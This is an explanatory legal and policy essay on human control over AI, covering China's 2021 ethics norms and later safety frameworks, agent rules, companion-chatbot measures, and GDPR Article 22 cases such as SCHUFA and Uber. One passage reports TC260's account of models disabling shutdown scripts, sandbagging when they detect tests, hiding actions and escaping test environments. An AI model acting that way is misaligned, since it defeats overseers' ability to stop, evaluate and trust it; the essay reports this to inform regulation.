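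Article 3(4) gives all these powers to 人类, which means human beings or humankind. Other articles use more specific terms, such as 用户 (users) for those protected by Article 16 and 相关主体 (relevant parties) in Articles 17 and 19. Under the next item in Article 3, 人类 are ultimately responsible for AI. Humankind as a whole cannot pay compensation, so the word there most likely distinguishes humans from machines. Article 3(4) can be read the same way, as giving the final decision to a human rather than the system, without specifying which human.

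It is easy to infer who can refuse or exit a service. Only the person receiving it can do either, and Article 16 explicitly mentions users.

At least three parties could hold the power to suspend a system: the user, the operator or the transport authority. Giving it to the user makes sense for a robot in the user's own kitchen, but in a shared system it would let a single passenger halt dispatch for the whole city, which cannot be the intention. The operator is a more natural choice for a shared system. The transport authority is also possible, because the "relevant parties" whom suppliers should help under Article 17 might include regulators. But that article covers intervention in accordance with the law, so an official would need to find the authority in some other text. Under Article 7, those who manage AI must also define the limits of their powers and must not infringe people's rights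 by using those powers improperly. An official who cited Article 3(4) to switch off a company's system would therefore have a weak legal basis.

### From controllable systems to loss of control

The committee issued its first text on AI in June 2019. The English version is titled *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and calls the committee the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence. One of the eight principles is that AI should be safe and controllable, and that systems should also become steadily more transparent, explainable and reliable. The text gives no powers to anyone. It treats controllability as a quality of the system, which an engineer could improve without giving users any say. The 2021 norms keep this idea in Article 12, on research and development, but they also describe control as something people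 are entitled to exercise.

Later texts mostly dropped the right to refuse, leave or suspend an AI system. In October 2023 China proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative to other governments. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, published by the foreign ministry, calls for AI technology to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. Under its clause on human control, developers should make AI more explainable and predictable and ensure that it always remains under human control. The initiative does not include that right. Unlike the norms, it gives states a form of control by saying that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and accept the jurisdiction of its laws.

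The AI Safety Governance Framework then turned the initiative into more practical advice. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 to carry out the initiative, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. The framework's list of future risks included AI that acquires outside resources by itself, copies itself and tries to take control from people. Its most useful passage on control advised users in key sectors to avoid relying entirely on AI for decisions, to record the cases in which people reject its decisions, and to be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. For the ride-hailing company, that would mean keeping enough telephone dispatchers to run a reduced service, so that a manager could use her power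 to suspend the system without stopping the service entirely.

Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. The government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). It added a fifth governing principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) took the document as evidence of growing concern in China about losing control of AI and the abuse of open-source models. It describes TC260 as the country's most influential AI standards body, so the change probably reflects more than one author's interest.

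TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. The framework's fifth principle ends with the words 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control", exactly the same words that close Article 3(4) of the 2021 norms. In the 2021 norms, those words followed a list of things people may do. The framework replaces that list with a call to build systems of law, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, with particular attention to agents whose behaviour gets out of control.

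The framework also covers a risk that the 2021 norms did not address, which is that a system may not stop when someone exercises the right to suspend it. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, TC260 cites industry reports that a few models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after users told them to shut down. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour poses new challenges to controllability, interruptibility and the validity of safety tests. The validity of tests affects the other two, because a regulator who tests a stop control on a model that detects the test learns little about how the control will work in ordinary use.

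Chinese developers' own systems are part of this worry. The newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites incidents of agents escaping test environments as evidence that China and the United States need direct channels for their companies and researchers to share safety information.

According to the framework, the developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, by rules that outsiders struggle to audit and users cannot adjust. Users of an open model can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot fix every copy at once. In the norms' terms, the provider of a closed model keeps most of the control, while control of an open model passes to whoever runs the copy. China's leading developers mostly release open-weight models, so the spread of altered copies is the more pressing problem for Chinese regulators.

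None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they manage the risks of AI products. If an accident happened at the ride-hailing company, an inspector could therefore ask why it had ignored published advice. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央广网, an official at a cyberspace research institute described an evaluation system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

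### Ethics review

Ethics review is more forceful because it can delay a project before anyone builds the system. In 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies issued general measures on ethics review in science and technology, which require an institution's own ethics committee to examine sensitive research first. For activities on a special list, the institution must also obtain a second review from experts convened by a local or sectoral authority. Trial measures issued in 2026 cover AI specifically.

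The 2023 list has three entries on AI. One covers systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. Another covers algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes. The third, which is the closest to the subject of human control, covers highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. It would probably cover a system that drives taxis but not one that only matches passengers with drivers.

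Reviewers look at whether a system is controllable, which is also one of the basic requirements of the 2021 norms. The industry ministry's August 2025 draft of the AI measures linked controllability to robustness, meaning whether a system still behaves properly in unusual conditions. But a robust system is not necessarily under human control. A driverless taxi may cope with fog, roadworks and a fallen tree and still give a passenger no way to stop it. A committee that checked only robustness would approve systems that fail the fourth clause of Article 3(4).

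Ethics review is also limited because it happens early, when a committee sees only a plan and perhaps a prototype. An agent that starts using new tools every month may be a different system by the time it has users. Review therefore lets experts refuse a project on the public's behalf at the start, but the public has no power of its own later.

### The policy on AI agents

The 2026 policy on AI agents, 智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见 (roughly, "implementation opinions on the regulated use and innovative development of agents"), returns some of the control to users. It aims to secure their authority over what agents decide to do, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), which presents the policy as part of an effort to turn general principles about control into concrete rules. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping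 human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers have prepared for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers have warned about.

Naming users as the holders of decision power is a real change from Article 3(4), which refers only to "humans". But companies could comply in very different ways. Suppose a woman asks an agent on her phone to arrange a weekend in Chengdu. If she must confirm each payment, she makes the final decision on spending, but not the forty smaller choices that led the agent to a particular hotel. The company might instead let her set a budget of 3,000 yuan in advance and allow the agent to book anything below it. She would then decide once, in general terms, much as the commander in the weapons debate does when she sets an area and a time limit. Frequent confirmations protect her better in principle, but people who see forty of them in an evening tend to stop reading them.

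Implementation opinions are policy documents that set goals for departments and companies. A regulator usually needs a more specific rule before it can fine anyone. One part of this policy calls for stronger industry self-discipline, and companies have already produced a text in response.

### The industry convention of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, 20 organisations released a self-discipline convention on the development of AI agents. They include Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Douyin, Huawei, Xiaomi, Baidu and the state research institute CAICT, according to the news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布*, 2026). The convention's eight measures cover subjects such as trust between agents, safety, governance and users' rights. The founders promise to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public.

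Under the pact's safety measure, signatories undertake to improve technical systems for risk assessment, monitoring, behaviour control and 异常熔断, a circuit breaker to stop abnormal behaviour, according to 崔 (2026), in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, a report for the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The aim is to keep agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or getting out of control. Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice-president, told the newspaper that Tencent's approach is to keep agents' work open to monitoring, intervention and a halt at any point, and to block high-risk operations automatically.

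A circuit breaker stops an agent automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. This is an advantage when the agent works too fast for anyone to follow, but it gives no one the power to stop the agent for reasons the designers did not anticipate. If the agent in the Chengdu example books the right hotel for the wrong weekend, the software detects nothing abnormal. Zhu's description includes intervention by people, so it is closer to Article 3(4) than the convention's clause is, but it describes one company's practice.

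The convention's main purpose, connecting agents from different companies so that they can find one another and share tasks, also makes stopping them harder. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering pointed out to 崔 that an agent may keep calling on tools, models and other agents as it works. If the travel agent has handed the hotel booking to a second company's agent, which has asked a third company's agent to pay, halting the first may leave the other two running. Somebody would have to pass the halt along the chain. Ao Li of CAICT said that connections across companies and platforms were still at the stage of technical trials, so there is time to build this in.

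| Text | Provision on control | Who holds the power | Who must make it possible | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Decide, refuse, leave, suspend | "Humans" | Everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI | Ethics norm without penalties |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Keep AI under human control | "Humans" | Developers | Diplomatic proposal |
| Safety framework 3.0, 2026 | Prevent loss of control | "Humans" | Developers, service providers and users | Guidance that regulators may use as a benchmark |
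| Ethics review | Approve or reject sensitive projects | Ethics committees and experts | The institution doing the work | Compulsory for the activities covered |
| Agent policy, 2026 | Decide what an agent does | Users | Companies, once departments write detailed rules | Policy document |
| Agent convention, 2026 | Circuit breaker for abnormal behaviour | Unspecified | The 20 founding organisations | Voluntary |

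### What the requirement is for

Some readers see Article 3(4) as consumer protection. The articles on informing users and letting them leave AI mode support this reading, as does the wider pattern of Chinese regulation. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that information control was a central goal of the early rules on recommendation algorithms, but that the rules also restricted price discrimination and protected workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Since 2022 they have also let people switch off personalised recommendations. The driver in the example therefore has firmer protection from those binding rules than from the norms. However, Article 3(1) gives priority to the public interest, which complicates this reading. A passenger's wish to avoid automated dispatch might have to yield if the city considered the system necessary for traffic.

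Another reading, which Chinese scholars have developed in the language of national security, treats human control as a defence against AI that nobody can stop. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, 翁 (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for the kind of AI accident that the state must rule out in advance. He argues that existing approaches manage the process and its results but give too little attention to who or what creates the risk and to effects on later generations. His remedies include safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and redundant systems that keep working when one part fails. Under this approach, the ability to halt a system matters a great deal and must be secured before the system goes into use, while an individual's right to leave a chatbot is almost irrelevant. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 and colleagues, 2026),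 a report by researchers at Fudan University on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence, takes up related questions.

This reading fits the 2025 and 2026 frameworks much better than it fits the norms. In 2021 the committee did not discuss systems that resist being switched off, and two of the four powers it listed would not help against such a system. People who cite Article 3(4) as early evidence that China feared runaway AI are probably reading later concerns into it.

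The third interpretation is that "human control" means, in practice, state control of the companies that build AI. No text says this, but the institutional arrangements suggest it. The internet regulator guided the drafting of the framework, and authorities convene the experts for the second ethics review. The list for that review includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, a category that concerns political stability more than a user's ability to switch a system off. The state broadcaster's summary of framework 3.0, in 央广网, assigns supervision to government and the main responsibility to companies, which must build safety into a product at every stage from design to withdrawal.

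Critics of this interpretation can point out that the state does not always get its way. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, notes that Alibaba and Tencent reportedly refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme, and describes AI rule-making as sometimes contentious. Companies also helped write both the framework and the agent convention. They have their own reasons to want agents that stop when told to, since customers will not give a payment password to an agent that won't.

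The user-protection reading is most convincing for refusal and exit, where the norms name users and later rules have made parts of the idea binding. It is least convincing for suspension, where the operator and the state are more plausible holders of the right. Scholars on a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences project published a model statute in 2023, which DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), but it is an unofficial draft. Without a statute that ranks the holders, the texts do not resolve a conflict between them. If the dispatch manager wanted to suspend a faulty system during a flood and the city wanted it to keep running so that people could get out, both could claim to be the humans in control.

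## The power to refuse an AI service and to leave it

A user refuses an AI service when she declines to let it act on her at all, and exits when she leaves partway through. Of the four powers in China's 2021 norms, these two suit an individual user best because neither stops the system for anyone else. This makes both powers easy to grant but limits what they achieve. If a hiring tool marks down applicants with a regional accent, an applicant who refuses it protects only herself, and the tool still gives low scores to others with that accent.

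### Refusing an automated decision

China's legislature enacted a right of refusal in the Personal Information Protection Law, which it passed in August 2021, a month before the norms appeared. The law took effect that November. Under Article 24, a company that uses automated decision-making to send people information or advertising must also offer a version that ignores their personal characteristics, or an easy way to decline. If a decision significantly affects someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse to let the company decide by automated means alone.

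A rental platform might reject a tenant because of her credit score. To use Article 24, she must argue that the rejection affects her significantly, a threshold the article does not define, and that no person took part in the decision. She can hardly tell from outside whether anyone did, and the platform could defeat her claim by having an employee glance at each score. Even if she succeeds, the article does not specify who must decide instead, or how soon. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, at least mentions human intervention. The Chinese right is enforceable, though. She can sue the platform if it rejects her request, and in serious cases regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

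### Switching off recommendations

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, issued by four government bodies, took effect on 1 March 2022. Under Article 17, a provider must give users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the provider must stop making recommendations immediately. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels the algorithm has attached to them, so someone who once searched for baby clothes can remove the label "new parent" and keep the rest of her feed.

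The EU's nearest equivalent is Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. It applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option for each of their recommender systems that does not use profiling, which is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A platform could comply by showing posts in chronological order or by showing the most popular posts in the country. Users who choose either option no longer get a personal feed, but an algorithm still decides which posts appear first.

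The Chinese rule applies to providers of any size, and a provider may go further by letting users turn recommendations off altogether. The EU rule carries much heavier fines, up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, compared with a maximum of 100,000 yuan under China's 2022 rules. Neither rule requires the non-personal feed to be the default, so users have to find the setting and rely on it staying in place. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed.

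### Leaving an AI companion

A companion chatbot can be harder to leave than a video app because it may answer "goodbye" by pleading with the user to stay. China covers this situation in its Interim Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services, which five government departments issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they also provide such interaction.

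Article 19 requires the provider to offer a convenient way to exit the service. When a user asks to leave, whether by button, voice or typed keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly. It must not obstruct the user's exit by continuing the interaction or by similar means.

The word for "promptly" is 及时, which the law firm City-Yuwa translates into Japanese as "without delay". The 2022 rules on recommendations use a stricter word, 立即, "immediately". The difference might be only a few seconds, but that is long enough for a chatbot to make an emotional appeal. *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), by 崔靖梓, a legal scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, argues that the system must respond at once and must not use emotional pressure to delay the user. It also proposes a blacklist of manipulative designs, including those that make users feel guilty about leaving. Under the current Measures,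 a regulator would have to fit a guilt-inducing farewell under "continued interaction" or under Article 8, which bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions harmful to their interests. The Measures would probably allow a chatbot to ask "Are you sure?" once but not five times in a row.

Stopping promptly could be dangerous if a user types the exit keyword while showing clear signs of suicide or self-harm. Article 13 requires the provider to intervene with help when a user shows such signs, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The Measures do not rank this duty against the duty to stop, but a provider can largely satisfy both by ending the conversation and phoning the contact.

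The fines are small for a large company, and for an app with hundreds of millions of users, an order to stop the service is a greater threat. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning and order a correction. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

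### The withdrawals of July 2026

Several of the largest providers withdrew their companions before a regulator could order it. On 3 July ByteDance told users of its Doubao app that custom agents would go offline on 15 July; Tencent's Yuanbao had removed a similar feature on 30 June. Alibaba's Qwen published its own notice on the morning of 4 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen gave users six days before humanlike and user-created agents would close on 10 July, with the remaining agent functions to follow on 15 July. These "agents" were mostly chatbots with a fixed persona, used for role play, companionship or language practice. *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (China Economic Review, 2026) distinguishes them from agents that perform tasks such as booking hotels.

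Doubao's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason, and Qwen's gave upgrades and maintenance. Neither attributed the closure to the Measures. The dates leave little doubt that the two are connected, but the Measures do not ban companions for adults. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, where they could still build characters. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. Companies could not tell how much feeling turns a conversation into "emotional interaction", so some preferred to close the feature. The Measures also provide for lighter or stricter supervision depending on the type of service, but the business news outlet Yicai reported that regulators had not published the standards for this when the notices went out. Some users suggested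 identity checks or a paid version as alternatives to closure.

For many users the loss was serious. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming who had talked for more than five hours a day to a character modelled on a video game figure. She said she understood the business and regulatory reasons, but felt that the abrupt closure disregarded users' rights. Other users urged people to call the authorities and the companies in protest, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026).

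### No right to stay

The complaint is hard to make in legal terms. Article 19 lets the user end the interaction, but the Measures do not stop the provider from ending it too. Under Article 20, a provider that closes a service must tell users beforehand or, if that is impossible, publish a notice without delay. The article sets no minimum notice period, so Qwen's six days' notice appears to have been enough. Children have even less claim to stay, because Article 14 bars providers from offering minors a virtual partner or relative and lets guardians block particular characters.

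Article 16 does give users some claim to their data, by requiring providers to let them copy or delete past interactions, including chat records. Qwen's notice explained how to export conversations from the latest version of the app and warned that it would delete the data after the closure, according to IT之家's *阿里千问：拟人化互动类智能体、用户自建智能体7月10日下线* (2026). Doubao let users view and save their records until 15 October, after which they could no longer see or recover them in the app. Users who missed the deadline had little recourse, because the Personal Information Protection Law normally requires a company that stops providing a service to delete the personal information it collected for it. The rule is meant to protect privacy, but it works against users who want the company to keep their records.

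A saved transcript is also a poor substitute for the companion. It records what the character said, but the character's behaviour also depended on ByteDance's or Alibaba's model and on whatever the service had stored. One woman had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a Doubao character based on her former boyfriend. She moved her data to Maoxiang and then paid for a new version on another platform, but told Sixth Tone that it never felt the same.

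Contract law might offer more. 崔靖梓 argues that a provider may be in breach if it improperly interrupts a service or deletes memories it had agreed to keep. This would help paying customers most. Beijing News reported that one complaints platform had received 344 complaints about such agents by 15 July, including one from a buyer of an "AI girlfriend" membership who said the app had promised unlimited chat and then demanded an upgrade. A free user whose terms of service let the company change the product at any time has a much weaker case. Damages for distress require serious psychological harm, so ordinary sadness would not qualify.

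A full right to stay would go too far, because it would oblige companies to run unprofitable products indefinitely and protect the dependence that the Measures are supposed to prevent. The woman with the 35,000 messages described her chatting as an addiction that made her cling to the past. But the same dependence makes a sudden closure harmful. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, wants platforms to help users save memories, move characters elsewhere and mourn. A minimum notice period and a duty to export a character's settings in a format other apps can read would achieve much of this at modest cost to the provider.

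### Refusing when there is no alternative

Losing an AI companion can be painful, but people don't need one to get a job or a pension. Where people depend on an AI service, a right to refuse it may be useless. A job applicant who declines an automated interview may not get an interview at all. A benefit claimant is in a worse position because she cannot switch to another welfare office the way she might switch banks.

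In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The last of its five principles was "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", according to EPIC's *AI Policy*, an overview by an American privacy group. Under this principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", and to reach a person if the system fails or they want to contest its result. The human alternative should be accessible and effective and should not place an unreasonable burden on the public. Without this last condition, an agency could offer a human alternative with too few staff and too short opening hours for most people to use.

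The Blueprint was never binding and stated that it was not US government policy. Part of it took effect in March 2024, when a White House budget office memo told federal agencies to provide, where practicable, an opt-out from AI that affected people's rights. Systems used solely to detect fraud were exempt, so a claimant flagged by such a system could not have relied on the memo to opt out. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memo with one that calls for human oversight and a way to appeal in high-impact uses but has no general opt-out. The Blueprint is now available on an archived copy of the Biden White House's website. States could still adopt the opt-out principle, although, according to EPIC, a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too onerous.

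Existing hiring rules do not always guarantee candidates an alternative to automated assessment. New York City requires employers to notify candidates before using certain automated hiring tools and to tell them how to request another selection process, but under the city's implementing rules, employers need not provide one. California's regulations exempt some hiring tools from the right to opt out if the employer uses them only to assess how well a candidate would do the job, and if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

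However, some laws require an alternative. China's Barrier-Free Environment Law of 2023 obliges public service venues that handle health care, social insurance, banking or bill payments to keep traditional services, including staff who can process a request in person. Legislators wrote it mainly for older and disabled people, but any pension claimant who cannot or will not use the automated system can still go to a counter. Under Chinese rules on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025, a business may not make a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. That method can be a card or a password, with no person involved. The EU's directive on distance sales of financial services, by contrast, entitles the customers it covers to deal with a person.

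These duties cost money, and the cost rises as fewer people use the counter. A government may be tempted to let the human service decline until almost everyone gives up on it, so a duty to keep a counter open needs a standard for waiting times. Even a short wait does not guarantee an independent decision, because the clerk may type the claimant's details into the same software and read her the result.

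## The power to take the final decision

A clerk who only reads out a program's answer has hardly decided anything. A rule that a person must take the final decision therefore raises the question of how much that person must do for the decision to count as theirs. Opening the file might be enough, or the person might need to be able to justify the result without referring to the software.

Companies care about the answer because human review has two legal roles. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, explains that review determines whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and that data protection law can also require it. A company that can show genuine review before the decision is not subject to the special rules on automated decisions, while one that can't must usually offer a review afterwards to anyone who asks.

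### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so people don't need to invoke it (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023). A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

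European regulators ruled out a literal reading of the word "solely" in guidelines last revised in February 2018. That reading would let a company escape Article 22 by having an employee press a key. Human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) restates the regulators' test in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary. Under the guidelines, that person should also consider all the relevant data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), likewise advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

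Suppose a housing association uses software to score applicants for flats and recommend whom to reject. A trainee who needs permission to override a recommendation lacks authority. A manager who is allowed to override it but does not know what the score measures lacks competence. An experienced officer may have both and still fail the test if she can see the score but not the application.

The guidelines do not specify how often a reviewer must disagree with the software. That is sensible, because an officer who agreed with it in all of 1,000 cases might have been rubber-stamping, or the software might have been right each time. An outsider therefore cannot apply the test from the results alone, without also knowing what the officer read.

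### When a score is itself the decision

The software and the person who signs the final decision are often in different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She then asked the agency for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the lenders decided whom to lend to.

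The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice held that producing a score with such a determining role is already an automated decision under Article 22, so the article applies even if a loan officer at the bank later signs off.

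The court wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score might not be a decision if a landlord treated it as one consideration among five. SCHUFA therefore cannot tell from its own software whether it is making decisions, because that depends on what its customers do. The court also set no threshold. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 low scorers clearly meets the description, but a bank that refuses 80 may not. Even a 99% refusal rate is ambiguous evidence, because officers who carefully studied 100 hopeless applications might also refuse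 99.

The remedy is also awkward, because if SCHUFA must provide a person to review OQ's case, that person can correct the score but cannot grant the loan.

### Drivers dismissed with human approval

Uber's defence in Amsterdam was stronger than SCHUFA's because its own employees had reviewed the cases. The company had deactivated four drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It explained that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* reports that the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021.

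The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The court said the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", Fountain Court Chambers reports. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating his account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened in his case.

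Both courts considered the same two-person procedure, but the appeal court demanded evidence of what the reviewers had done in each case. An interview is useful but imperfect evidence of human influence on the decision, because Uber could interview a driver and ignore what he said. A reviewer could also reach an independent view from a month of trip records without calling anyone.

The court ruled on two related cases the same day, one against Uber and one against its competitor Ola. Drivers asked how the companies' systems matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability of fraud. In the Ola case they also asked about an "earning profile", according to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers* (2023). The court granted most of these requests. The companies had to disclose the factors they used and the weight of each in general terms, and could not withhold everything as a trade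 secret. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply with the ruling on deactivated drivers, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

However, the appeal court held that this right to an explanation applies only when a decision is solely automated. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's regulator adopted. Under the Dutch reading, a driver can lose the right to learn how the software assessed him if an employee carefully reviewed his case.

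In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 in cases where it found no human involvement. These included temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. Uber plans to appeal. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says the suspensions were usually brief, Reuters reported (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

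A Dutch class action now seeks to apply Article 22 to everyday operations. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimants argue that Uber breaks the prohibition when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides, and that none of the exceptions applies. If they win on both points, Uber would have to change how the service works. Adding reviewers would not help much, because no employee could consider each ride while the passenger waits.

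### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

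The Act writes the regulators' idea into statute, but it also makes automation easier. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A company may let software take most significant decisions if it informs people, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask for it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. For most other decisions, a company whose reviewers approve the software's results without properly considering them must provide the safeguards, but it has not necessarily broken the law by automating.

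The most detailed official account of what a reviewer must do is in the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It has five criteria:

- The person reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome.
- They are able to influence that outcome.
- They have the discretion and authority to change the decision.
- They have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks.
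- They take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement in the decision. By contrast, if a clocking-in system records that an employee is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, the manager has made the decision.

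The draft also exempts software that just applies a rule a person has already set. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made that decision itself, even though a machine rejects the others. The exemption is reasonable for payment cards but harder to apply to a long list of rules about people.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account (Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026)). With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore lower the standard for benefit decisions, for example, without passing another Act.

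Practice lags behind the guidance. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO also found that many employers probably rely on solely automated hiring decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

### Judges, doctors and insurers

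Rules for particular professions can be simpler because they name who must decide. In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts. The opinion allows AI to help with tasks such as finding similar cases and drafting documents, but AI may not replace the judge, however far the technology advances. AI output serves only as a reference, and judges make the decisions and are responsible for them. Users may also decline AI help or stop using it at any time, a rule that closely follows the 2021 ethics norms.

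The opinion does not specify how much work a judge must do before adopting a draft. It also supports systems that flag judgments that deviate from those in similar cases. A judge who departs from the usual result may therefore have to explain herself to a superior, while a colleague who accepts the software's suggestion does not. This may discourage her from using the power to take the final decision that the opinion gives her.

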